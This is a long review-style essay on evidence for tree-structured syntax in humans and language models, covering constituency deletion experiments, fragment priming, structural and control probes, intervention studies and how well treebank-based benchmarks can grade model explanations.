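People do still use hierarchical structure to interpret some phrases. The phrase "second blue ball" could mean the second of the blue balls, or a ball that is both second in the row and blue. *Hierarchy in language interpretation* found that people interpreted such phrases by hierarchical structure, [second [blue ball]], and not by word order. A neural network could imitate this, but it stopped generalizing like people once its training data included ambiguous cases.

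Uddén and colleagues (2019) reviewed evidence from brain imaging and concluded that a network of frontal and temporal regions helps to build hierarchies in music as well as language. This supports hierarchy in general, but it cannot show whether "boy" belongs with "has" or with "talked".

### A puzzle about missing words

*Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation* (Liu, Xiang and Ding, 2024) provides the strongest behavioural evidence that people and language models share structure. A revised version, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, included 372 participants who spoke Chinese, English or both.

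Each participant read about a man named John with a peculiar way of speaking, who would say "she had" for "She had an idea". They were then asked what he would say for "We put some orders together". The answer "We put together" removes "some orders", which is a constituent, while "We put some" removes "orders together", which is not. The instructions never mentioned grammar or deletion, and a single example fits many rules, including "keep the first two words".

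Liu and colleagues gave the same puzzles to ChatGPT, using a version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023. On simple sentences that they wrote in matching Chinese and English versions, people and ChatGPT removed a whole constituent at these rates:

| Language | People | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 87% |
| Chinese | 97% | 43% |

The people in the English row were Chinese speakers who had learned English as a second language. All four rates were significantly above chance, which Liu and colleagues estimated by deleting random runs of neighbouring words. For example, the test sentence "His parents rushed to his side" contains 14 runs of two to five words, and four of them are constituents ("His parents", "rushed to his side", "to his side" and "his side"). Someone who deleted one of these runs at random would delete a constituent about 29% of the time.

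People and ChatGPT also shared a subtler preference about which constituent to delete. After an example in which John dropped the object of a verb, they had to decide what he would drop from a sentence such as "The accident happened on Saturday night". Both tended to remove "on Saturday night" in English but only the equivalent of "Saturday night" in Chinese. Both phrases are constituents, so the rule "delete a constituent" does not explain why people and ChatGPT favored the same one in each language.

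In a separate experiment with sentences from treebanks, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 1 Pro and Llama 3 70B, all from 2023 or 2024, gave results generally consistent with ChatGPT's. They also trained a small GPT-2 network on the task without first training it on ordinary text. It had access to each word's position and general properties, but it needed about 100 worked examples to match ChatGPT's rate and at least 500 to match people's. Simple cues from individual words are therefore unlikely to explain answers based on a single example.

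Finally, they tried to recover whole trees. They paired each test sentence with many different examples, so that participants would delete different parts of it. In their illustration, participants see "John found the cat" 1,000 times and delete these words:

| Deleted words | Times | In [John [found [the cat]]]? | In [[John found] [the cat]]? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the cat" | 530 | yes | yes |
| "found the cat" | 440 | yes | no |
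| "John found" | 30 | no | yes |

The first tree accounts for 97% of the deletions and the second for 56%, so the method chooses the first. On real sentences, the best trees accounted for about 80% of the deletions by people and by ChatGPT, and they overlapped with the treebank's trees more than expected by chance.

### What the puzzle leaves open

The method always returns a tree because it searches only among trees. The best tree fits about 80% of the deletions, so it summarizes them well but not completely. A reader of the linguistics blog post about the study, Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring* (2025), objected that recognizing one constituent is not the same as representing the whole sentence as nested constituents. Participants might just remove words that seem to belong together.

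Mark Liberman, a linguist who writes for the same blog, showed in *Latent trees* how much of this information is available from counting word pairs. In a large collection of medical abstracts, "sickle cell" occurs 10,561 times and "cell anemia" 2,422 times, which suggests the grouping [[sickle cell] anemia]. "Rat bile" occurs 203 times and "bile duct" 22,366 times, which suggests [rat [bile duct]]. His point is that text written by people who use constituents will contain traces of them, so it is no surprise that a model trained on such text is sensitive to constituents. The model could still use those traces in many ways.

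Liu and colleagues also tested nonsense sentences such as "The obvious summer lies on the retrieval", where familiar word combinations help little. ChatGPT still deleted constituents more often than chance, although it often refused to answer. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer took the large drop in performance as a sign that information about particular words is intertwined with whatever syntax the model uses. The reviewer also called the task "meta-linguistic", meaning that it requires reasoning about language instead of just using it. Liu and colleagues replied that they had shown only that a treelike representation can influence behaviour when people or models infer a rule. That claim is reasonable, but it leaves open whether ChatGPT builds the same groups when it translates a sentence or answers a question about it.

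Liu and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to write out each sentence's parse tree. These trees explained its deletions less well than trees recovered from those deletions. The task a model is doing therefore matters, and at least for this older model, the stated parse is an unreliable guide to the word groups that affect its behaviour.

The study also contains evidence that people depart from the treebank. On newspaper and magazine sentences, people often deleted an annotated constituent in less than 75% of trials. Many of the misses were not wrong groupings. In one set, people deleted nothing, or added or reordered words, in about 17% of trials, and they deleted several words that did not form a constituent in only 7%. But the supplement to the published article, *Active use of latent tree-structured sentence representation*, suggests that the structures in people's heads may also not match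 the annotation, so someone could delete what they perceive as a unit and get no credit because the annotators did not mark it.

One pattern in the data fits this explanation. In sentences like "The students look at the complex equation", people could remove "at the complex equation" or only "the complex equation". They removed only the noun phrase more often when the verb and preposition often occur together, like "look at" (a correlation of 0.44 across 30 sentences). ChatGPT showed the same tendency (0.56). Both apparently avoided splitting "look at", although it is not a unit in the treebank's tree.

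### Priming by fragments

Psychologists have long used priming to study sentence structure. People who have just read aloud "the boy gave the book to the girl" are more likely to describe an unrelated picture with the same structure, even if the two sentences share no main words. Many researchers took this as evidence that the mind stores something like the rules of a phrase-structure grammar.

Nielsen and Christiansen (2023), in *Does he hears a prime I prefer the?*, asked whether fragments that are not constituents have the same effect. Participants saw three words at a time and decided as quickly as possible whether the sequence could occur in an English sentence. The correct answer was yes for "with a great" and no for "under while scar". Without telling participants, the researchers arranged some of the fragments in pairs that shared no words. The second fragment in a pair had either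 the same sequence of word classes as the first or a different one.

In the first experiment, 40 students responded 32 milliseconds faster on average when the word classes matched than when they did not (849 versus 881 milliseconds). A second experiment, with 57 students, found a difference of 31 milliseconds, but this was less certain because its 95% interval just included zero. The second experiment also included pairs with the same word classes in reverse order, such as "me again and" followed by "or how you". Students responded 58 milliseconds faster to matching pairs than to these reversed pairs, which is strong evidence that the effect depended on the order of the word classes and not just on which ones appeared.

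They also searched transcripts of telephone conversations and found that speakers repeated each other's sequences of word classes. They excluded repetitions that shared words or that the priming of whole constituents could explain. Earlier work on the same corpus, however, had found that pairs of word classes were less likely to recur soon afterwards if they crossed a phrase boundary than if they fell within a phrase, though the crossing pairs did recur over longer stretches of conversation.

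Nielsen and Christiansen expanded this work into a 2026 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They described its four experiments, with 40, 40, 200 and 200 participants, in *Are Trees Real?*, an interview on Because Language. One finding was that people who had seen "knew that she" accepted "wondered if you" faster than people who had seen "example of an".

The linguists raised two objections, both of which the experiments had addressed. The first was that people might mentally complete a fragment and be primed by the resulting constituent. To test this, Nielsen and Christiansen compared fragments such as "live in a" (verb, preposition, determiner) with complete phrases such as "live in a car". If people were completing the fragments, the complete phrases should have primed them more strongly, but they did not. The second objection was that some fragments might be constituents. Nielsen admitted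 that this had happened in the first experiment, where "of the best" is a constituent in "He is one of the best" but not in "He is one of the best dancers". For later experiments, Nielsen and Christiansen searched a large corpus for sequences that are almost never constituents, such as those ending in "in the".

Nielsen cautioned that "we can't claim to show that there are no trees". Christiansen doubted that people use trees in conversation at all, because they have only a few hundred milliseconds to reply, but he called this a hypothesis. The experiments support Nielsen's more modest claim. Participants can decide whether "wondered if you" could be part of a sentence without working out what a sentence means, so they could rely on familiar sequences for this task and still use constituents for interpretation.

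### Units that overlap

The two studies are compatible because stored sequences and hierarchical phrases can serve different purposes. In "I want to dance", most grammars group "to dance" together, which helps explain what the speaker wants. But people say "want to" so often that it has become "wanna", which crosses the boundary between the phrases. A speaker can produce "wanna" as a single piece and still understand dancing as the thing wanted. Daniel Midgley, one of the interviewers, similarly suggested that people may process language in shallow chunks at some times and in deeper, treelike ways at others.

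Christiansen proposes that sequences of word classes link larger familiar expressions. This would explain how people join "I want a" to "peanut butter sandwich" without first building a full tree, but the proposal has been tested less thoroughly than the priming effect.

If people use both kinds of units, no single tree can contain all of them. Two groups in a constituency tree must either be separate or have one inside the other. "Look at" and "at the equation" share the word "at", but neither contains the other:

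```
[look at] the equation
look [at the equation]
```

A treebank can record only one of these groups, and it records the second. An explanation that reports both would lose points for the first, even if it described how a person groups the words. The same would apply to an explanation of a model that had learned "look at" as a unit from text, as ChatGPT's deletions suggest it might have.

### Sentiment that does not follow from the parts

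A tree can also group the words correctly and still be a poor guide to how people arrive at a phrase's meaning. Sentiment benchmarks often rely on the idea that a phrase gets its sentiment from the sentiments of its parts. This works for "very good", but "break a leg" is a friendly wish despite the injury it mentions. In *Confirming the Non-compositionality of Idioms for Sentiment Analysis*, Hwang and Hidey calculated scores for idioms from their individual words, compared them with people's ratings of the whole idioms, and found no discernible relation.

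The sentiment of ordinary phrases can also be hard to predict. *Sentiment Composition of Words with Opposing Polarities* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) studied phrases that mix positive and negative words, such as "happy tears". For most of these phrases, the words' parts of speech and positive or negative labels were not enough to predict the sentiment reliably. Neither the last word nor the most emotional word was a strong guide. But a system that also used word vectors, which carry more of each word's meaning, was right over 80% of the time. So the sentiment of these phrases may still depend on the meanings of their words, but a positive or negative label leaves out too much of that meaning.

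In *Non-Compositionality in Sentiment*, Dankers and Lucas (2023) developed a method for collecting human ratings of how far a phrase's sentiment departs from what its parts would suggest. They applied it to 259 phrases and used the resulting dataset, NonCompSST, to evaluate sentiment models. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) collected human ratings of how compositional a phrase's meaning is in general.

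People rated each phrase in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank separately, so the rating of a whole idiom can be correct even if its sentiment has nothing to do with its parts. But the rating of "a leg" doesn't help explain the sentiment of "break a leg", because nobody who knows the idiom gets its friendly tone from the leg. If a model also treats the idiom as one piece, a faithful explanation might give a phrase inside it a score unrelated to that phrase's rating, which would lower the explanation's score on benchmarks such as phrase ρ.

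### When an explanation does not match the treebank

An explanation may therefore differ from a treebank even if the explanation is faithful and the model composes as people do. The treebank may follow a convention that another scheme reverses, leave out a sequence that people store whole, or divide an idiom that people learn as one piece.

Researchers can easily check for the first cause, since software converts between Universal Dependencies and SUD. If an explanation that links "boy" to "has" fails under one scheme and passes under the other, its failure reflects the annotators' choice. An explanation that links "The" to "Mary" and leaves out "boy" fails under both, so the schemes' disagreements don't explain its failure. Even then, the result shows only that the explanation departs from what the schemes have in common. Researchers would have to test people on that sentence, as Liu and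 colleagues did, to find out whether the explanation departs from how people understood it.

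## What do syntax probes show about the structure a model uses?

If language models used trees like those in a treebank, grading explanations against one would be reasonable. Probes provide the most direct evidence for such trees. Since 2019, researchers have used them to recover dependency trees from the activations of many language models, often quite accurately, but it is harder to show that the models use these trees.

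### A tree made of distances

*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) starts from the fact that distances between words can describe a syntax tree. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "the small dogs sleep", both "the" and "small" depend on "dogs", which depends on "sleep". So "the" is one link from "dogs" and two links from "sleep". Joining the words that are one link apart recovers the tree, except for the direction of the links.

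Their structural probe tests whether the distances between a model's word vectors match the distances in the tree. The vectors contain much besides grammar, so the probe first multiplies each one by a matrix B, which can stretch some directions and discard others:

d(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

Here h_i and h_j are the vectors of two words, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. Training fits B to sentences with annotated trees, so that d is as close as possible to the number of links between every pair of words. The language model stays the same.

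Here are some invented vectors for the example sentence:

```
the   = (1, 0, 0, 9)
small = (0, 1, 0, 5)
dogs  = (0, 0, 0, 3)
sleep = (0, 0, 1, 2)
```

Suppose the last number has nothing to do with grammar, and the probe learns a matrix that deletes it.

| Pair | Links in the tree | Squared distance between full vectors | Squared distance after applying B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the, small | 2 | 18 | 2 |
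| the, dogs | 1 | 37 | 1 |
| the, sleep | 2 | 51 | 2 |
| small, dogs | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| small, sleep | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| dogs, sleep | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Hewitt and Manning turn the distances into a tree by computing the minimum spanning tree, which connects all the words with the smallest possible total distance. After applying B, this tree links "the", "small" and "sleep" to "dogs", and all three links are correct. With the full vectors, it links "the" to "small" instead of "dogs", so only two of the three are correct. The probe's main score is the share of correct links, which is 100% with B and 67% with the full vectors. This score doesn't include the direction of the links. Hewitt and Manning train another probe for that, which estimates how far each word is from the top of the tree.

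Ordinary distances would not work, even for these four words. "Dogs" would have to lie halfway between "the" and "small", and also halfway between "the" and "sleep". That would put "small" and "sleep" in the same place, although they are two links apart. With squared distances, each link can have its own direction, as in the example. Hewitt and Manning also found that squared distances worked better in practice.

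They tested BERT and ELMo, an LSTM-based model from 2018, on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank.

| What the tree comes from | Share of correct links |
|---|---|
| Linking each word to the next one | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% |
| The same vectors after an untrained LSTM layer | 59.8% |
| ELMo's first trained layer | 77.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The untrained layer is the most useful comparison because it mixes information between words but has learned nothing about English. The probe still scores 59.8% on it, so the trained layer's additional 17 points are better evidence of what ELMo learned than its total of 77%. The trees also occupy few dimensions, since accuracy stopped improving once B kept 64 or 128 of the 768 or 1,024 in each vector.

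Another reason Hewitt and Manning used distances is that annotators' choices of heads can be somewhat arbitrary, as in phrases like "to Mary". With distances, a model can differ from the annotation on these choices and still encode roughly the same structure. The probe still partly depends on the annotation, because the choice of head can change the distances. In "The boy has talked to Mary", "boy" and "talked" are one link apart under Universal Dependencies but two under SUD.

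### Could the probe have learned the task itself?

A probe learns from annotated examples, so its success may come from its own training instead of the model's. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) check for this by giving the probe a second task with random answers. Each word in the vocabulary gets one answer, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. If the real task is tagging parts of speech, "dogs" might get tag 17 of 45 in every sentence. If the real task is finding each word's head, each word gets a random rule that attaches it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

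The language model cannot have learned these answers. A probe can only get them right by recognizing each word and memorizing its answer. Hewitt and Liang subtract accuracy on the control task from accuracy on the real task and call the difference selectivity. These are some of their results for ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
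| Parts of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Heads, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Heads, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The probe with a hidden layer finds heads more accurately than the simpler bilinear probe. But its lead is even larger on the random answers, so its advantage may come from memorization. Judging layers by selectivity rather than accuracy can also change which one looks best. A linear probe identifies parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but it is more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0).

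Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need controls but object to this design. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. The best strategy for the task is pure memorization, which makes it unlike real language. Researchers have kept using control tasks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents them as a baseline for probes.

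Even a highly selective probe shows only that the information is available. Hewitt acknowledges this in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the method. The original question was whether a model learns syntax, but a probe tests a "proxy question", whether the model encodes syntax in a form that this probe can extract. In the invented example, the tree is in the first three numbers of each vector. If the model's later layers used only the fourth number, the probe would still score 100%, even though the tree would have no effect on the output.

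### Do clearer trees go with better grammar?

If models rely on the trees that probes find, we might expect models with clearer trees to make fewer grammatical mistakes. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 models, including GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models were released between 2019 and 2024 and have 14 million to 8 billion parameters.

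They trained three syntax probes on each model, using automatic Universal Dependencies parses of the Penn Treebank:

- the structural probe
- a variant that rotates the vectors and then stretches or shrinks each dimension separately
- a probe that picks out each word's head, and so has to get the direction of the link right

Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe, because a better model might do well on both grammar and probes just by having better vectors in general. The control probe predicts how far apart two words with the same part of speech are in GloVe, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector. That distance should depend on the words' meanings and not on the sentence's structure. When they put the same word into ten very different sentences, the control probe's output hardly changed.

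The measure of grammar was accuracy on BLiMP's minimal pairs. A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence than to the unacceptable one. The regression of BLiMP accuracy on probe accuracy then used one data point per model.

| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Rotated variant | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
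| Head | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, same layers as the structural probe | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, same layers as the head probe | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a model whose trees are ten percentage points more accurate tends to score 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. No syntax probe significantly predicted overall BLiMP accuracy; only a control probe did, and its slope was tiny.

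Agarwal and colleagues also ran the regressions separately for each of BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena. Two of the 39 combinations of syntax probe and phenomenon were significant after correction for multiple tests. Both involved agreement between a pronoun such as "themselves" and the noun it refers to, with p-values of 0.019 for the structural probe and 0.002 for its rotated variant. The researchers are cautious about this result because the control probe significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, which should be unrelated to what that probe measures. Their caution is sensible, but the pronoun result remained significant when they added the control probe to the regression, so general vector quality, as that probe measures it, is a poor explanation for the result.

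For subject-verb agreement, where one would most expect a tree to help, all three slopes were slightly negative and none was significant.

### One link at a time

A whole tree contains many links that don't matter for a particular minimal pair, so Agarwal and colleagues picked out the one link that should matter most in four difficult sets of sentences. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", that link connects "prints" and "aggravate", because "prints" makes the verb plural.

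The Universal Dependencies annotation scheme links a subject to the main verb and not to an auxiliary such as "have", so Agarwal and colleagues dropped all sentences in which the auxiliary agrees with the subject. That left only 236 of the 1,000 pairs in one agreement set and 345 of the 1,000 in the other.

They then counted how often the structural probe and the model matched, meaning that either the probe found the link and the model got the pair right, or both failed. In three of the four sets, the two matched between 40% and 60% of the time for most models. They conclude that whether the probe finds the link does not predict whether the model gets the pair right.

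This figure is less informative than it seems, because it also depends on how often each of them succeeds. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 pairs right and the probe finds 50 of the 100 links. These are the possible results:

| | Successes overlap as much as possible | Successes are unrelated | Successes overlap as little as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| Both fail | 10 | 5 | 0 |
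| Match | 60% | 50% | 40% |

With these totals, the match for this model would be between 40% and 60% however closely finding the link was related to success. If the model and the probe each succeeded half the time, the match could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and a result of 50% would be good evidence that the probe's success was unrelated to the model's. Accuracy varied widely among the real models, so the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

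Another of their tests avoids this problem. For each model, they compared the accuracy of the probe's trees on pairs the model got right and on pairs it got wrong. Only 8 of BLiMP's 67 sets had five or more models, out of 32, whose trees were significantly more accurate on the pairs they got right.

### What the missing correlation means

The data from Agarwal and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that probe accuracy does not predict grammatical performance "at all". The structural probe's slope and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.30. The true slope could be zero, but it could also be 0.30, in which case a model whose trees score ten points higher would score three points higher on BLiMP.

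A relationship would also be hard to see among models that are all fairly good at both tasks. If nearly every model encodes the trees well enough to handle agreement, the remaining differences on BLiMP may come from something else, such as rare words. The control probe's results fit this explanation. It was meant to measure the general quality of a model's vectors, and even that was only weakly related to BLiMP accuracy. Including some models with very poor grammar might reveal a clearer pattern.

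A correlation across models also doesn't show what happens inside any one of them. Every model could use its trees even if the best model isn't the one whose trees are easiest to read. Agarwal and colleagues note that they didn't change the models' activations and that other kinds of syntax probe might give different results.

Still, the study's 32 models provide almost no support for inferring that a model's grammatical judgements come from parse trees just because the model scores, say, 80% on a structural probe. Evaluators therefore have little basis for using probe scores to justify benchmarks that require explanations of those judgements to match the trees.

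### Nearby words and deep trees

Probe scores are usually averages over ordinary text, where most links are short. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) examined the variation behind these averages. They trained the structural probe and an extension of it, the Polar Probe, on Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large. The Polar Probe also uses the angles between vectors to read each link's direction and type.

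On sentences from the web, both probes did worse when the linked words were far apart or deep in the tree. At a depth of ten links, they did about as well as raw activations without a trained matrix. The predictability of the words made little difference. Diego-Simón and colleagues take this as a sign that probes should work better on nonsense sentences than on long or deep ones, although they also cite earlier work in which probes failed to generalize to nonsense sentences.

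They then generated 80,000 sentences to separate these factors. They inserted adverbs to move a subject away from its verb without adding another noun, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". A distance of three words lowered the probes' accuracy on the subject-verb link by about 40 percentage points. Distance affected accuracy more than depth did. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", "fox" and "protects" are the deepest pair in the tree, but they are adjacent, and the probes found their link more easily than those of the outer pairs.

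The Polar Probe did particularly badly on sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big". It tended to link the verb to both "keys" and "cabinet", so most of its parses were wrong. It made more mistakes when the nouns were both singular or both plural, and when the verb had the wrong form. People make related errors with such sentences, but Diego-Simón and colleagues consider the similarity superficial because people rarely have trouble with a single short phrase like "to the cabinet".

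The probes still did far better than a baseline that linked words mainly by how close they were in the sentence, and overall they were more accurate than the raw activations. So they find grammatical information, but their trees are distorted.

Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several reasons for the distortion. Most links in the training data join neighbouring words, which may bias the probe toward such links. The models may encode syntax in a curved shape that a linear map cannot capture, or they may not encode long links accurately. An evaluator would need to know which of these is true. Suppose a probe links "are" to "cabinet", but the model reliably chooses "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The model must then keep track of "keys" in some way that the probe's tree does not show. An explanation that pointed to "keys" would describe the model more accurately than the probe's tree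 does.

### Changing what a probe reads

Researchers can test whether a model uses a property by altering its activations and observing the output. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removes information about a property, such as parts of speech, from a model's activations, passes what remains to the layer that predicts words, and measures how much the predictions change. If the model was using the property, its predictions should get worse.

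One study found that high probe accuracy does not mean that a model uses the property to predict words. It also applied its method to earlier claims that BERT processes language in the stages of a traditional language-processing system, and gave a new interpretation of what BERT's layers do.

Erasure can remove too much or too little. It may also remove other information that is encoded together with the property, and the predictions would then get worse because that information is gone, even if the model doesn't use the property. It may also miss a second copy of the property, stored in a form the method doesn't detect, so that the model would seem not to need the property when it does.

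*What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) made a more specific prediction, using sentences with two possible parses, such as "Anna knew Ben and the cat ___ hungry". If Anna knew Ben, and the cat was hungry, the missing word is "was". If she knew that both of them were hungry, it is "were". The researchers altered the model's activations until a probe decoded one parse or the other. If the model uses the parse, pushing its activations toward the plural reading should make it assign higher probability to plural words.

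This happened when Tucker and colleagues used distance probes to alter a masked-word model. Changing certain layers, including 6 to 14, made plural words significantly more likely, and a similar test with a different ambiguity gave similar results. The predictions moved in the direction the grammar requires, so damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. These results are much better evidence than a probe score that the model uses syntactic structure.

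Altering depth using the depth probe, however, did not consistently change the predictions here, even though depth can be very easy to read. In Hewitt and Manning's study, a depth probe found the top word of the tree in about 90% of sentences on BERT-large.

According to Agarwal and colleagues, the effects that Tucker and colleagues found were not robust across models or probes. They also cite Eisape and colleagues (2022), who altered GPT-2's internal states while it was generating text, so this approach is not limited to models that fill in a missing word. The experiments show that dependency structure can influence some predictions of some models. To use dependency structure as a benchmark, researchers would have to show that it influences the particular model and behaviour they want to explain.

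### Which annotation fits the activations?

Even if models contain trees, those trees may fit one annotation scheme better than another. Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, compared Universal Dependencies with SUD, which more often makes function words such as "has" and "to" the heads. They combined the distance and depth probes to get trees with directed links, and tested multilingual BERT and ELMo in 13 languages.

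Universal Dependencies fitted better than SUD on average across the languages. With BERT, its average advantage was at most 3 percentage points in any single layer, and 4 points using a weighted average of all layers. In Italian and Japanese, the difference was over 10 points in some layers. Basque leaned toward SUD, while Turkish, Finnish and Korean had no clear preference overall. Most of the languages that favoured Universal Dependencies have many prepositions or similar words, which the two schemes treat differently.

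This could mean that the models prefer to connect content words directly. But Kulmizev and colleagues found that the advantage was closely related to tree height, which is the number of links from the top word to the most distant one. In "The boy has talked to Mary", the height is two under Universal Dependencies and three under SUD. Across the 13 treebanks, the average heights are 4.2 and 5.9, respectively. The advantage of Universal Dependencies was larger in languages where SUD added more height, with a correlation of 0.82.

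When Kulmizev and colleagues trained full parsers on top of BERT, the parsers found the correct heads 89.9% of the time for Universal Dependencies and 89.6% for SUD, which is not a significant difference. So SUD trees are harder to extract with the structural probe but not harder to learn in general. Diego-Simón and colleagues later found, in other models, that the probe does badly on deep structure. BERT's apparent preference for Universal Dependencies may therefore come at least partly from the probe.

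An evaluator cannot safely use these scores to choose the "right" scheme for a benchmark. The probe can recover both kinds of tree from the activations fairly well, and a difference of 3 or 4 points is small for making that choice.

### A difference that the trees leave out

A model's activations might also contain grammatical distinctions that a dependency tree does not record. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, looked for one in 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen families. They trained structural probes in the usual way and applied them to 1,000 sets of three questions like these:

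| Question | Links between "him" or "he" and the last verb | Probe distance compared with the first question |
|---|---|---|
| What did she see him eat? | 1 | – |
| What did she expect him to eat? | 1 | longer |
| What did she think he ate? | 1 | shorter |

The distance in the tree is the same in all three questions, so a perfect probe would give the same distance each time. But in most layers of each of the 13 models, the probe's distance was shorter in the third question than in the first, and longer in the second. The differences were typically 0.1 to 0.3, on a scale where one link should equal 1.

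The word "to" separates the pair in the second question, which may explain the longer distance. It cannot explain the shorter distance in the third question, because the words are adjacent in both the first and the third. The main verbs also differ in meaning, so Chen and Chin compared "What did she expect him to eat?" with "What did she expect he ate?". In every model, the pair was again closer together in the version with "he ate".

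Chen and Chin explain this with phases, which are the stages in which the grammar builds a sentence in Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program. Once a phase is complete, later operations cannot reach most of its contents. "He ate" is a full clause with a tense, so it forms a phase that contains both words. "Him to eat" does not form such a phase, and the edge of a smaller phase separates "him" from "eat". Chen and Chin propose that models represent words as closer together when they are in the same phase.

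Phase theory alone does not predict the result. As Chen and Chin acknowledge, phases restrict what a grammar can do but do not specify distances between vectors, so their explanation needs the extra assumption about closeness. "He ate" also contains the same inner phase edge as "him to eat", which should push the words apart. The result follows only if the shared clause pulls them together more strongly than the edge pushes them apart, which phase theory does not require. Agreement between "he" and a past-tense verb is a simpler possible explanation.

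To rule it out, Chen and Chin kept the words the same and changed only the model's activations at the main verb, for instance by replacing those for "expect" with those for "think". They measured the distance between "him" or "he" and the last verb, and the distance between "what" and "him" or "he". Under the phase account, one distance should grow while the other shrinks, and the reverse exchange should have the opposite effects. All four predictions held in 8 of the 13 models. In 11 models, at least one of the exchanges moved both distances as predicted. Chen and Chin have no general explanation for the exceptions, but suspect that in one of them, Qwen3 4B, the original pattern depends more on surface features or length than on phases.

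The words were the same before and after the exchange, so their length, order and agreement cannot explain the change. But a model also learns from text that "think" tends to come before "he ate" and "expect" before "him to eat". Inserting one verb's activations could change what the model predicts will follow, and this could change the distances even if the model represents nothing like a phase.

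The finding is better supported than the explanation for it. The models treat "he ate" and "him to eat" differently, and the number of links in a dependency tree does not capture this difference. Chen and Chin leave open whether the models' behaviour depends on it, because they measured how their exchange affected other activations, not the words the models predict.

### What the wider literature supports

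In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles, published up to July 2025, on syntax in transformer language models. Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information. Studies that noted where the probes worked best most often reported the middle layers. Graichen and colleagues point out that some of this success may reflect a tendency to publish positive results, but with so many studies in agreement, it is hard to doubt that transformers encode a good deal of syntax.

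The evidence covers a narrow set of cases. English is the only language studied in 69% of the articles, and 58% of the individual results are about BERT and its variants. Much of what researchers know about syntax in transformers is therefore about models that fill in missing English words, rather than the models that now write text for more than a billion people.

Evidence about use is scarcer still, since only 19% of the studies changed something inside a model to see what would happen. Graichen and colleagues also found a mismatch between behaviour and probe results, which fits the results of Agarwal and colleagues. On tests of behaviour, models do better on agreement than on phenomena that involve both grammar and meaning, such as which words a negation allows, but probes succeed about equally often on all of them. If probe results showed how well models can use syntax, they should be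 worse where the models' behaviour is worse.

Studies that do intervene on a model may support a claim about something smaller than a full syntax tree. Graichen and colleagues describe one in which Ferrando and Costa-Jussà (2024) found parts of the model Gemma 2B that handle subject-verb agreement in English and Spanish. Shifting the activations for Spanish sentences toward those for English ones switched the predicted verb between singular and plural. This is good evidence that the model uses those activations to select the verb's form. It does not show whether the model identified the subject by following a dependency tree, by using a simpler cue, or in some way that no treebank records.

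## Can a model's own structure be found without assuming a grammar?

The syntax probes described above learn from annotated trees, so they can only show how well a model's activations fit a structure that someone has already proposed. Other methods rely on fewer assumptions about grammar, but they all rely on other assumptions, such as that vectors combine in a particular way or that the model builds a tree.

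### Fitting a network to a given tree

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, measures how well a simple compositional system can imitate a model's vectors. The evaluator supplies a tree for each input and chooses a way to combine two vectors, such as adding them. An algorithm then fits a vector to each basic part so that the combined vectors come as close as possible to the model's. The remaining distance is called the tree reconstruction error.

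Suppose for simplicity that a model represents each phrase by a single number: 5 for "red apples", 3 for "red cars", 4 for "green apples" and 2 for "green cars". If "red" is 2, "green" is 1, "apples" is 3 and "cars" is 1, adding the word values gives all four numbers exactly, so the error is zero. If the model's number for "green cars" were 6, no values for the four words would fit all four phrases.

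The error means little unless the evaluator restricts how the parts may combine. Andreas proves that without such a restriction, a lookup table can always reduce the error to zero when no two inputs share a tree.

The error modestly matched human judgement when addition was the combining function. Andreas trained vectors for words and two-word phrases on 250 million words of text, then compared the errors with people's ratings of how far a phrase's meaning follows from its words. Phrases that people rated less compositional tended to have larger errors (correlation −0.34). "Application form" and "polo shirt" had some of the smallest errors, and "lip service" and "nest egg" some of the largest.

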